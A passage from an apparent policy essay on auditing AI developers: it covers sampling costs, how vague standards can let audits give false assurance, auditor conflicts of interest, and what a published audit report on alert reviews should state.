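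Sampling is a modest part of the expense. If each alert takes half an hour to review and each release takes a working week, the design above takes about 355 hours. Increasing the weekend sample from ten alerts to 22 adds six hours. Most of the expense probably comes from learning how the company works, arranging secure access and hiring people who can judge what they see. A smaller sample would save little of that expense, all of which could be wasted if the sample is badly chosen.

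The developer can save on the rest by appointing one person to handle the auditor's requests, as Homewood and colleagues suggest, and by using automated records in place of some interviews. Brundage and colleagues would reserve the more expensive audits for the developers whose models pose the greatest risk. This helps small companies, but not a safety team at a leading developer that has to choose between preparing for an audit and investigating an incident.

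### The objection that audits give false assurance

A weak audit may be worse than none if it makes customers and governments less careful. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found this danger in ASB 018, a standard for auditing software that analyses DNA samples in American criminal cases. Auditors are meant to restrict the software's use according to the failures they observe, but the standard is vague enough for an audit to comply without setting any limits. The software can then gain credibility from an audit that never established the conditions under which the software fails.

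An AI standard that required only a "representative" sample would have the same flaw, because an auditor could pick five convenient alerts and call them representative. The standard could instead specify who draws the sample, from which list, by what method and with what minimum chance of detecting a given rate of lapses. A minimum chance of detection is better than a fixed number of items, because 59 alerts may be enough for one purpose and far too few for another. Auditors may still treat any minimum as sufficient, so they also need the freedom to follow up whatever looks wrong.

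The auditor's conflict of interest is another source of false assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose looking for other ways to pay auditors and having a body like the PCAOB inspect their work. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. But the proposal would also subject such organisations to closer scrutiny, which makes it look less self-serving.

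Employees may mislead the auditor too, by withholding what they know because they fear retaliation or would lose money if a release were delayed. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A design that starts from raw logs depends less on employees' candour, but it can't replace an employee who knows about a model that never appeared in the logs.

Much of the false assurance could come from how developers publicise the result. In the minimalist version of the compliance review, the developer announces that a review took place but need not publish the findings, so a reader can't tell whether the reviewer opened 69 alerts or only read the policy. A useful report on the example above would state that the auditor drew 59 of 39,600 weekday alerts at random from the monitoring program's own log and found that a person had reviewed each one. It would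 also state that if 1% of alerts had gone unreviewed, a sample of this size would include none of them more than half the time.
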